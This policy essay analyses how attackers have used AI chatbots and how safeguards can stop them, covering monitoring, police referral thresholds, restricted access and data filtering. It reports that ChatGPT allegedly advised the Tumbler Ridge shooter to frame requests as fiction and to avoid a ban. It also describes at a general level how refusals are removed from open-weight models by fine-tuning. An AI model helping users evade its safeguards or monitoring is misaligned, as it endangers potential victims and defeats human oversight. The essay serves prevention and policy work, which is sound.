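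The Board could not tell whether the members of Lapsus$ wanted different things or whether some ran their own campaigns under the group's name. Either way, it would have been hard to predict the next victim from the group's motive. Lapsus$ had tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram and polled them on whom to target next. Letting its audience help choose victims made the group close to the indifferent attacker in the economic models.

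The desire for attention also made these hackers careless. In at least one case, attackers announced that they were inside a company's network before they had finished stealing its data, which allowed the company to shut them out. An attacker who wanted only money would have had more reason to keep quiet.

In 2023, a London jury found that a teenage member of a hacking group had hacked the game developer Rockstar while on bail. The police had confiscated his laptop, so he used a television streaming stick, a mobile phone and the television in his hotel room. The particular tool mattered little to someone with his skills, and only detention stopped him. A judge later sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

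The Board could learn so much about Lapsus$ only because the group boasted in public, so this account probably makes such hackers look more attention-seeking than they are. Some victims also declined to take part in the review, and experts had trouble telling Lapsus$'s attacks from those of similar groups.

### Plots that involved chatbots

Lapsus$ was most active before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, investigators have found chatbot conversations on the devices of a growing number of attackers. In October 2026, ICCT published an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that involved chatbots. The analysis covers cases where AI may have helped someone prepare an attack and excludes those where people used AI only for propaganda.

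This selection leaves out most of the world. It omits, for example, a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that an al-Qaida-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand.

Even within Europe and North America, outsiders often learn that an attacker used AI long before they learn how. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal whom they suspected of planning a school attack. They alleged that he had used AI in the planning, but details of the case remain secret. The alleged use could be anything from asking for a bus timetable to getting detailed help with a weapon.

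The few cases with a fuller public record show that attackers have asked chatbots for different things. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, wanted approval. He had told an AI companion called Sarai about his plan, and it encouraged him. GNET describes a political motive mixed with fantasy, in which Chail saw himself as a Star Wars villain and Sarai as an angel he would meet again after death.

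Chail had a fixed goal, since no other victim would have satisfied him. It would have made little difference if the chatbot had refused to discuss weapons, because he already had a crossbow. Challenging his plan might have done more, but he was mentally ill, and nobody can know whether he would have listened.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote that he knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan with a user. GNET pointed out in December 2025 that this was no longer true.

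### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks

On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck filled with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device like this.

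Police said the soldier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets sold for shooting practice, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available online and warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

The chatbot probably saved the attacker time more than it gave him new abilities. He had years of military training, and he could have looked up the law on fireworks in minutes. Many harmless users ask the same questions, so refusing to answer them all would be hard to justify.

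In notes that the police released, he denied that the attack was terrorism and called it a wake-up call. He wrote that Americans pay attention only to spectacle and violence, and that he needed relief from the memory of friends he had lost and people he had killed. He wanted attention for a message and also seems to have been in despair. He resembles a disruption-seeker because many other spectacles might have served him equally well, but he apparently wanted the damage to persuade people of something.

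The Palm Springs bomber had a clearer doctrine. He objected to creating life because of the suffering it brings, and in material he posted online, he looked forward to ending all life on the planet. On 17 May 2025, the 25-year-old set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four people.

His beliefs are very close to the third ideology on Kallenborn and Ackerman's list, which they had thought nobody had acted on yet. He wanted all life to end, but he bombed one building and killed only himself. The staff saved the embryos stored there.

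Federal prosecutors said that records from an AI chat application showed him researching how to make powerful explosions. They also accused a man in Washington State, who shared his beliefs, of helping him by sending large amounts of explosive material and visiting him to carry out experiments. The accused man died in custody before he could be tried.

If the accusation was true, the bomber had help from a supplier, a companion and a chatbot, and it is impossible to say how much the chatbot contributed. If the chatbot had refused, he might have built a weaker bomb, or he might have asked his friend instead. Better control of the materials would have hindered the plan no matter where he got his advice.

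Neither attack shows AI giving an unskilled person a new kind of weapon. Both fit the prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026) that AI will gradually lower barriers, including barriers to planning, instead of transforming terrorism overnight. But both attacks took place in the first half of 2025, and attackers can now use much more capable models.

### Boko Haram

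The most detailed evidence of attackers using AI comes from fighters with fixed goals. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both of the group's main factions had used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review missions afterwards.

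According to ADF Magazine, Boko Haram had specialised units and internal training for using AI, and its members used several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter's explanation of the appeal, from an interview with Juelich: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The advice seems to have changed how the group fought. In Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, a former member says his faction learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of fighters. The same faction also used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches, but found, like Aum's biologists, that instructions were no substitute for practice.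 Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

An organisation can get more out of a chatbot's mediocre advice than a lone attacker can. Boko Haram could try a suggestion, see what went wrong, ask again and teach the answer to others. The bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs each died in their only attack, so neither could learn from it. A lone attacker can still rehearse, but has less money, less help and nobody to carry on afterwards.

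Boko Haram's fixed goal also did not make the group easier to stop with refusals. ICCT concludes from Juelich's research that terrorist groups can easily get around chatbots' safeguards. Wanting territory makes some of an army's targets more predictable, but the army can still use a chatbot in many ways, from repairing weapons to planning patrols.

Juelich found no evidence that Boko Haram had used AI to build weapons of mass destruction. She writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. A group that hopes to rule a population has some reason not to poison it, but this is weak protection because Boko Haram has already killed many civilians.

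The interviews are limited evidence because former members may exaggerate or misremember, and they may differ from those who stay. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. Either way, much of what the fighters described probably involved models far less capable than today's.

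### Sorting the cases by motive

| Case | Main motive | How open the attackers were about targets | Known contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A new world after the apocalypse | Fairly open, though each attack had a purpose | None |
| Lapsus$ | Notoriety, money, amusement and perhaps politics | Very open | None |
| Windsor Castle | Political revenge mixed with fantasy | One person | Encouragement |
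| Las Vegas | Attention for a message, and despair | Probably open to other spectacles | Answers to practical questions |
| Palm Springs | Belief that life is suffering | Limited to targets that fitted the belief | Research on explosives |
| Red Fort | Jihadist cause | Unclear | Research on bomb-making |
| Boko Haram | Territory and religious rule | Limited by its war aims | Regular help with weapons and tactics |

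The two cases without AI, Aum and Lapsus$, come closest to general disruption. In the cases that involved AI, the attackers mostly wanted to send a message, advance a doctrine or fight a war. Seven cases chosen because they are well documented cannot establish that disruption-seekers rarely use chatbots to plan attacks, though that is one possible explanation. Another is that attackers with a cause are more likely to explain themselves in writing, which makes their cases easier to study. By contrast, investigators found no consistent cause behind the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024.

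Motive predicted the attackers' choice of target better than their choice of method. Chail had only one intended victim, and the Palm Springs bomber chose a clinic that stood for what he opposed. But Aum worked on several kinds of weapon at once, and Boko Haram asked chatbots about subjects as different as explosives and motorcycles. A safeguard that blocks a single method would therefore have left many of these attackers with other options, even though their goals were fixed.

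Lack of skill reduced the harm in attacks with very different motives. Aum's germs did not work, the Columbine attackers' largest bombs did not explode, and the Palm Springs bomber killed only himself. Lapsus$ is the main exception, because its hackers could do great damage with simple tricks. If AI makes up for missing skill, its effect should be greater where attackers have so far been incompetent than where amateurs can already succeed.

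### Attackers who leave no record

Case histories mostly omit the people whom safeguards stopped, because someone who loses interest after a chatbot refuses to help usually never comes to the attention of the police. If refusals stopped nine out of ten people who asked for help with an attack, and the rest became known cases, the twelve plots on ICCT's list would be what remained of 120. If refusals stopped nobody, there would have been only twelve to begin with. The list would look the same either way, so it cannot show whether refusals work.

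The cases also leave out attackers who switched successfully without anyone noticing. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the user later attacks with a knife, investigators may record an ordinary stabbing and have no reason to look for the earlier conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company.

The number of attackers who have used a chatbot will also rise as more people use chatbots in place of search engines, even if the chatbots gave those attackers nothing they could not have found elsewhere. A rise therefore doesn't by itself show that chatbots made attackers more capable. Investigators can rarely tell from a dead attacker's phone what he could have done without AI.

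Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts at mass destruction may be a biased sample, because a successful attempt might look quite different. Aum's biological programme failed partly for reasons peculiar to Aum, such as its hierarchy, and a smaller group with one competent biologist might not have the same problems.

AI companies hold some of the missing evidence. Their logs contain the conversations in which a model refused, and often what the same user did next. A company could count how many people gave up, reworded the request or asked about a different kind of attack, and publish the totals without identifying anyone. The count would omit people who moved to a rival's chatbot, and the company would have to distinguish attackers from novelists and angry teenagers. But the totals would be much better evidence of how often would-be attackers give up or switch to another kind of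 attack than a list of attackers whom nobody stopped in time.

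## Spotting dangerous users and acting on warning signs

AI companies search their users' conversations for signs of planned violence, and can close an account or tell the police if they find any. This could stop even someone willing to switch weapons or targets, because it focuses on the person rather than one method. But it works only if attackers reveal their intentions and someone acts on the warning.

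### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company uses software to flag suspicious accounts and pass them to human reviewers. The reviewers decide whether the user broke the company's rules, which can lead to a ban, and whether to tell the police. In June 2025, a police referral required signs of "credible and imminent planning".

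That month, the software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CGTN (2026) relays press reports that her conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to DW. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

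O'Leary's letter of 26 February lists what OpenAI changed. The company made its referral criteria more flexible, since a dangerous user may never mention "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its software is to possible violence.

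Some of these changes seem to have come before the attack, because O'Leary dates the work on new criteria to "several months" earlier. She does not mention any search through old bans for accounts that met the new standard. Such a search would have taken fairly little effort, as the company already knew which accounts it had closed for violence. It might have brought this account to police attention in time, though nobody can know what the police would have done with the information.

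What ChatGPT told the attacker is still in dispute. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) points out that the article does not describe its sources. ChatGPT also reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a later media report alleging that ChatGPT helped her assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories.

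If the claim about fiction is true, the fictional framing may have weakened both the model's refusals and the checks made afterwards. A story that persuades a model to answer can also make the conversation look harmless to monitoring software and reviewers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The company faces several lawsuits. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

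### How often attackers reveal their plans

Research on how often attackers reveal their intent beforehand, known as leakage, gives some idea of how many a company could hope to notice. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 46.5% had told someone beforehand that they intended to do harm. The earlier studies it cites, most of them much smaller, had found rates from 58% to 87%.

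The newer *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) reports a higher leakage rate, 85.7% of 175 attackers. But it analyses only the 171 shootings with warning signs on record, out of 370 mass public shootings identified from 1999 to 2024. If none of the attackers in the other 199 leaked, the overall rate would be about 40%, close to Peterson and colleagues' result. The true rate is probably higher than either, because researchers can count only leakage that somebody noticed and later reported.

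Young attackers leak far more often. In the 2021 study, 18 of the 21 attackers aged 20 or under had leaked, compared with 41% of the older ones. Of the 13 who attacked schools for children under 18, 12 had leaked. This suggests that nihilistic attackers may be easier to detect, since they are often young and mostly choose schools.

But many attackers speak only in general terms. Of the 79 who leaked in the 2021 study, 44 had threatened violence without mentioning a shooting. A disruption-seeker may be vaguer still, because someone who would accept any of several targets may not have chosen one yet. Someone who wants fame has reason to talk about earlier killers, or how people will remember the attack, long before deciding where it will happen. A referral rule that requires a target, a method and a date is therefore likely to miss such attackers.

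Researchers disagree about whether people who want fame are especially likely to leak their plans. Hagy (2026), in *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, analysed 319 non-Islamist domestic terrorists who attacked in the United States from 2001 to 2020. Those who sought fame were about three times as likely as the others to announce their intentions explicitly, and those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely.

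These ratios may overstate the chance of catching such people in time, because Hagy's measure includes posts and livestreams made during an attack. They may also be circular, because investigators may conclude that someone wanted fame partly because he announced his plans.

Peterson and colleagues found no significant link between leakage and fame-seeking. Previous counselling raised the odds of leakage sevenfold, and having been suicidal before the attack raised them nearly fourfold. They conclude that leakage is more often a cry for help than a bid for fame. However, they recorded only 12 of the 170 attackers as fame-seekers, eight of whom leaked, so they could easily have missed a real link. Both explanations could also apply to the same person, since despair and a desire for fame often occur together.

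How others should respond to a leak depends partly on the motive behind it. Peterson and colleagues warn that criminal charges could deepen the crisis of someone who is asking for help, and that a bad response to one leak may discourage others from speaking.

None of these rates applies directly to chatbots. Most leakage in the American studies was to other people, and 69% of the attackers in Schildkraut and colleagues' study leaked by speaking or texting. Some attackers may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend because the conversation feels private, while others may tell it less because they want a human reaction. Boasting to a chatbot earns no status in groups such as the Com, so an attacker who wants that status is more likely to give himself away by asking for practical help.

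People who hear about an attack in advance often don't report it. Schildkraut and colleagues found that someone had told the police about only 45 of the 150 attackers who leaked their plans, although there was often plenty of time to do so. The attackers whose planning time could be established had planned for about ten months on average.

A report can be enough to stop an attack. Hagy describes a Maryland teenager who wrote a plan for two school shootings and wanted to kill a record number of people. Police arrested him in April 2024 after someone he had been in hospital with reported the document.

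### The warnings before Southport

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He killed three girls and attacked eight other children and two adults. Many people had warned the authorities about him, some nearly five years earlier.

In October 2019, when he was 13, he told the children's helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a boy who he said had bullied him. He admitted taking a knife to school about ten times, and the school expelled him. At his next school, he searched for American school shootings during a lesson and asked for a picture of a severed head.

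His teachers referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of becoming terrorists. The police officers who assess such referrals can pass a case to Channel, a panel of local agencies that arranges support, but they closed all three. The Home Office's *Prevent Learning Review* gives their reasons.

| Referral | Teachers' concern | Date closed | Officers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
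| 5 December 2019 | Carrying a knife, searching for school shootings | 31 January 2020 | No terrorism concern, and other agencies were already helping |
| 1 February 2021 | Social media posts | 17 February 2021 | The posts had no relevance to terrorism |
| 26 April 2021 | A search about a London bomb, and a strong interest in conflicts and the IRA | 10 May 2021 | No terrorism concern, and other services were meeting his needs |

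Six days after the first referral, he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, intending to attack the boy he had named. When staff chased him, he attacked a pupil at random instead. The assault was an early sign that he would attack someone else when he could not reach his intended victim, and Prevent officers knew about it when they closed the case seven weeks later.

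The Home Office's review found that the officers had mostly followed procedure but may have given too much weight to ideology. It concluded that they should have sent him to Channel after the first referral. Official guidance from June 2019 already covered people "obsessed with massacre" who had no particular group in mind, although some staff found it ambiguous. The officers needed a clear understanding that someone can be dangerous without an ideological cause more than they needed a new rule.

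Each closure also made the next warning look less serious, when three weak warnings together should have counted as a stronger one. The officer who assessed the third referral seems to have reused part of the form from the second, and a supervisor agreed to close the case partly because previous concerns had been "sufficiently addressed".

The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, examined every agency that had dealt with the attacker. Its most important finding is that none of them took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. They passed his case back and forth, lost information, and often explained away his violence as a result of his autism. The inquiry stressed that autism does not generally make people violent, but found that it increased the risk in his case.

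The best opportunity to stop him came in March 2022, when police found him on a bus with a knife and he said he had wanted to stab someone. The two inexperienced constables who dealt with him knew very little about his past and did not arrest him. The inquiry believes they would have arrested him if they had known his history. A search of his home would then probably have found an al-Qaeda manual on his computer and the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison. He later bought machetes.

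His parents found out in the final week before the attack that he was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone, but they did not tell the authorities. The inquiry concludes that the attack would not have happened if they had. It also considers that proper arrangements from December 2019 onwards would very likely have prevented the attack.

Such judgements are easier in hindsight, because the inquiry could read all the records together. The officers saw a few at a time, presumably among many referrals of teenagers who never attacked anyone. Still, the attacker had stated his intentions and already assaulted someone, which is much stronger evidence than most chatbot conversations would provide.

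Prevent has changed since the referrals. Since April 2024, its officers have been able to record a case as a "fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks" without identifying an ideology. The UK government has also reviewed the thresholds for intervention and strengthened oversight of repeat referrals. A senior officer must now approve closing a case. The inquiry wants one agency or structure to take charge of young people who pose a high risk of serious harm, and a single method of assessing risk that schools, police and health services can all use. Its second phase will consider how to set these up.

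In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not pass its warning to the police, whereas in the Southport case, teachers repeatedly passed on theirs and the agencies did too little with them. Having AI companies refer more users to the police would have limited value if the police then looked for an ideology, found none and closed the case.

### A thousand attackers among a billion users

It is much harder to find an attacker among all the users of a chatbot than among the pupils of one school. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. Software catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 other people. The share of flagged users who are attackers is

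$$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}000}{0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.0001 \times 999{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

or about one in 112. The software is very accurate by ordinary standards, but almost everyone it flags is innocent because attackers are so rare.

Both error rates in this example are optimistic. Software can catch only attackers who reveal something, so if half the attackers never do, it would find 450 instead of 900. The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the false-alarm rate applies to users or conversations. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, and each user had 100 conversations a year, it would flag about ten million innocent people annually.

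Human reviewers can reduce false alarms, and a large company could afford them. If each of the roughly 101,000 flagged accounts took ten minutes to read, nine people could review them all in a year. Deciding whom to refer is the difficult part. The table compares three possible rules, using invented but plausible figures for how many people each would select.

| Reviewers' rule | Attackers referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are attackers |
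|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 30% of flagged attackers and 0.1% of others meet it | 270 | 100 | 73% |
| Moderate: 90% and 1% | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Loose: 95% and 5% | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |

In this example, moving from the strict rule to the moderate one adds 540 attackers and 900 innocent people, or fewer than two innocent people for each extra attacker. The loose rule adds only 45 more attackers and another 4,000 innocent people, or about 89 for each extra attacker. OpenAI's old requirement of credible and imminent planning resembles the strict rule and would do worst against people who have not settled on a target. OpenAI was probably right to relax it, but the same argument does not justify relaxing it indefinitely.

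Many of the false alarms would involve people who have had violent thoughts. *Millions of adults in the US have seriously considered shooting someone* (Petrova, 2026) describes a national survey that found millions of such people. Almost none of them will carry out a mass attack, though some may be at risk of other violence or of suicide. Offering them help is a better response than spending counterterrorism officers' time on them.

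### The costs of acting on a warning

A mistaken referral to the police can do serious harm. Officers may turn up at the home of someone who was writing a novel or was in despair, and the visit may stay on record. AI companies also need to confirm who was typing, or people could use referrals to swat others.

Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. If people believe that a chatbot will report any dark thought, some will stop mentioning such thoughts, and the company won't be able to direct them to help. Peterson and colleagues' worry about discouraging leakage applies here too. Companies could reduce this risk by reserving police referrals for people who show signs of preparing an attack and responding to vaguer statements with an offer of support. O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to helplines in their own country or region.

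The Southport case suggests that companies should assess warnings together. A company could keep a record of earlier flags and send an account to a more senior reviewer after the second or third, even if no single flag would justify a referral. This would help with disruption-seekers, whose interest may shift between weapons or targets without ever becoming a detailed plan. However, the company would also have to keep sensitive information for longer about people who have done nothing wrong.

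A ban is easy for a company to impose but may achieve little on its own. It alerts the user, and the company can no longer see what that person does next unless it recognises a new account. Someone acting on impulse might give up after a ban, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker made a second account, and a banned user can also move to a rival chatbot. When a company considers someone dangerous enough to ban for violence, it should therefore decide separately and carefully whether to tell the police, and revisit that decision if its criteria for reporting change.

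### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies could catch more of the people who move between services, and judge them better, if they shared what they knew. Warning signs are often scattered across different parts of a person's life. In the cases Schildkraut and colleagues studied, the people who noticed an attacker's leakage typically came from more than one part of his life, such as friends, family and work. Online, a disruption-seeker might praise killers on a social network and ask a chatbot about weapons, and neither company would see both.

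Suppose that a social media platform separately flags half of the attackers and one in 1,000 of everyone else. If an AI company reviewed only the accounts that both had flagged, it would review 450 of the 900 attackers it had flagged and about 100 of the 100,000 people it had flagged by mistake. More than four in five of the people it reviewed would be attackers. The company would still need another way to look for the other 450 attackers.

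The real improvement would be smaller because the two sets of false alarms would overlap. A horror writer or true-crime fan could easily look suspicious to both companies. Sharing warnings can also spread one company's mistake. If several services close a person's accounts because the first one did, that person may lose access to much of the internet without learning why, and the other companies may mistake the first company's error for independent evidence against the person.

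Czerwinsky and Macdonald point to two existing groups that could do some of this work. GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist content online, started a Signals Community of Practice in early 2026, in which companies build a shared understanding of threats within legal and ethical limits. The Frontier Model Forum brings together leading AI developers to share safety information, but does not focus on extremism. Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want a channel for outside researchers to report what they see on smaller platforms, since those platforms are unlikely to join a formal scheme.

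Sharing general information about threats is easier to justify than sharing users' names. Companies can pass on a new slogan or a popular way around safeguards without identifying anyone, but this won't help them recognise someone a rival has just banned. To do that, they would have to exchange account details, with clear rules about how strong the evidence must be, how long they may keep it and how a user can appeal. Someone would also have to be responsible for acting on the combined warning. Otherwise, companies could pass it around much as public agencies passed around the Southport attacker's file.

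## Protections that do not depend on the attacker's motive

Monitoring finds only misusers whose behavior reveals them. Other protections apply to everyone, so nobody has to work out whether a user wants money, wants to cause damage or is writing a novel. For example, companies can restrict their most dangerous models to approved customers, and suppliers can check who is buying DNA or explosive chemicals.

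### Restricted access

The largest restricted-access schemes are for hacking, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. To find out how serious a software flaw is, a security team may have to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), but general-purpose chatbots often refuse to help. In an OpenAI test, the standard GPT-5.6 model completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while a version for vetted users completed 95%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

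In November 2026 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new.

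Google and Anthropic run similar schemes. Google's is for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected defenders first, according to Kovacs (2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

| Scheme | Company | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
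| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Help with defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Help with simulated attacks, and GPT-6 Cyber for some customers |
| Glasswing | Anthropic | Abilities that the public models might block |
| Fairwind | Google | Gemini 4 Argon without its restrictions on hacking |

The companies mainly check who applicants are and what they do for a living, so a bored teenager would fail whatever he wanted the model for. OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and later added levels for people who could show they were defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Organisations in Daybreak Red must also protect their accounts with more than a password, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

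An attacker might still get in through someone else's account. Lapsus$ relied heavily on stolen logins, and one hijacked account could now give such a group a model that refuses very little. The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each had a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker into its account, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18% with 20 organisations and about 87% with 200. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, which will help more defenders but also create more accounts to steal.

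Biology has fewer such schemes. In 2025 OpenAI announced one for vetted organisations in biodefence and the life sciences, and said it would consider the customer, the purpose of the work and the customer's own controls against misuse. Researchers have also proposed leaving dangerous knowledge out of the public model, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest keeping that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult.

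### Open-weight models and resold accounts

A company can refuse, monitor or ban only people who use its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can delete any classifier that came with it and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. O'Brien and colleagues note that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier attempts to prevent this.

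Removing a model's refusals takes some skill, but only one person has to do it, because anyone can then download the modified copy. The two modified copies that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with nearly every request. Refusals might put off most of the people who encounter them, but this attrition offers less protection when people can start with a copy that has had its refusals removed.

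Open-weight models lag behind the best restricted ones but catch up. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a few months". Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start, whose value depends on how many flaws they fix before everyone else has a similar model.

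The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames the recent growth in AI-assisted hacking partly on "illegal API resellers", criminals who sell access to the interface (API) that programs use to reach a company's model. A resold model still runs on the company's computers, unlike a downloaded one, so some safeguards still apply.

| Safeguard | On a downloaded open-weight model | On a resold account |
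|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Users can remove them | Still work |
| Classifiers | Users can leave them out | Still work |
| Monitoring and bans | No company sees the conversation | The company sees the seller's account, with many buyers mixed together |
| Referral to police | Nobody can make one | May lead only to the seller |
| Vetting of customers | None | The buyer avoids it |
| Removing dangerous training data | Works until someone teaches the model what it missed | Still works |

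### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They made a list of technical terms and, in their strictest version, removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the remaining data.

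On one test of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than guessing, but they matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

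Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented computing time. They estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to predict the properties of proteins but left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at others, and larger models lost more ability. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to model viral sequences. The filter's effect was also uneven across viruses, with retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounting for about three-quarters of that model's loss in ability.

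A newer method goes further than filtering out training text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly pushed a model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else. Restoring that knowledge through fine-tuning then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. At the same ratio, a $50 attack would cost $1,000. That is a rough guess, since they used a smaller model and ordinary medical knowledge, but many attackers could afford $1,000.

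Skill and data are probably bigger obstacles than money. A teenager acting alone may be unable to fine-tune a model, while a group with one competent engineer could do it and share the modified model. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a method that disrupts the model's processing of such information, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and pasted text.

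*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well from training data, but considers filtering the safer option while other safeguards are so weak. Filtering works best for specialised subjects such as virology. No developer could remove everything a model might say about knives or crowded places, and a model that knew nothing about them would be of little use.

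### Controls on DNA and explosives

Advice from a chatbot is of limited use to someone who can't get the materials or work with them. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s have involved the poison ricin, and that none caused mass casualties, mostly because the attackers' preparations were impure. In November 2025, Indian police arrested a doctor who had allegedly turned his flat into a ricin laboratory. He had used search engines and a chatbot to research chemicals and suppliers, but had not managed to isolate the poison.

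Controls on materials apply wherever an attacker gets advice, including from an open-weight model. To make many kinds of virus from scratch, a person needs custom DNA, which specialist companies produce. Companies that screen orders check the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. Many began screening voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

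Screening can fail badly. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The failure is less alarming than it sounds because turning fragments into a working virus takes considerable laboratory skill, but screening is supposed to stop the few people who have that skill.

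In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain toxic. That is a large improvement, although the researchers tested the designs only on computers.

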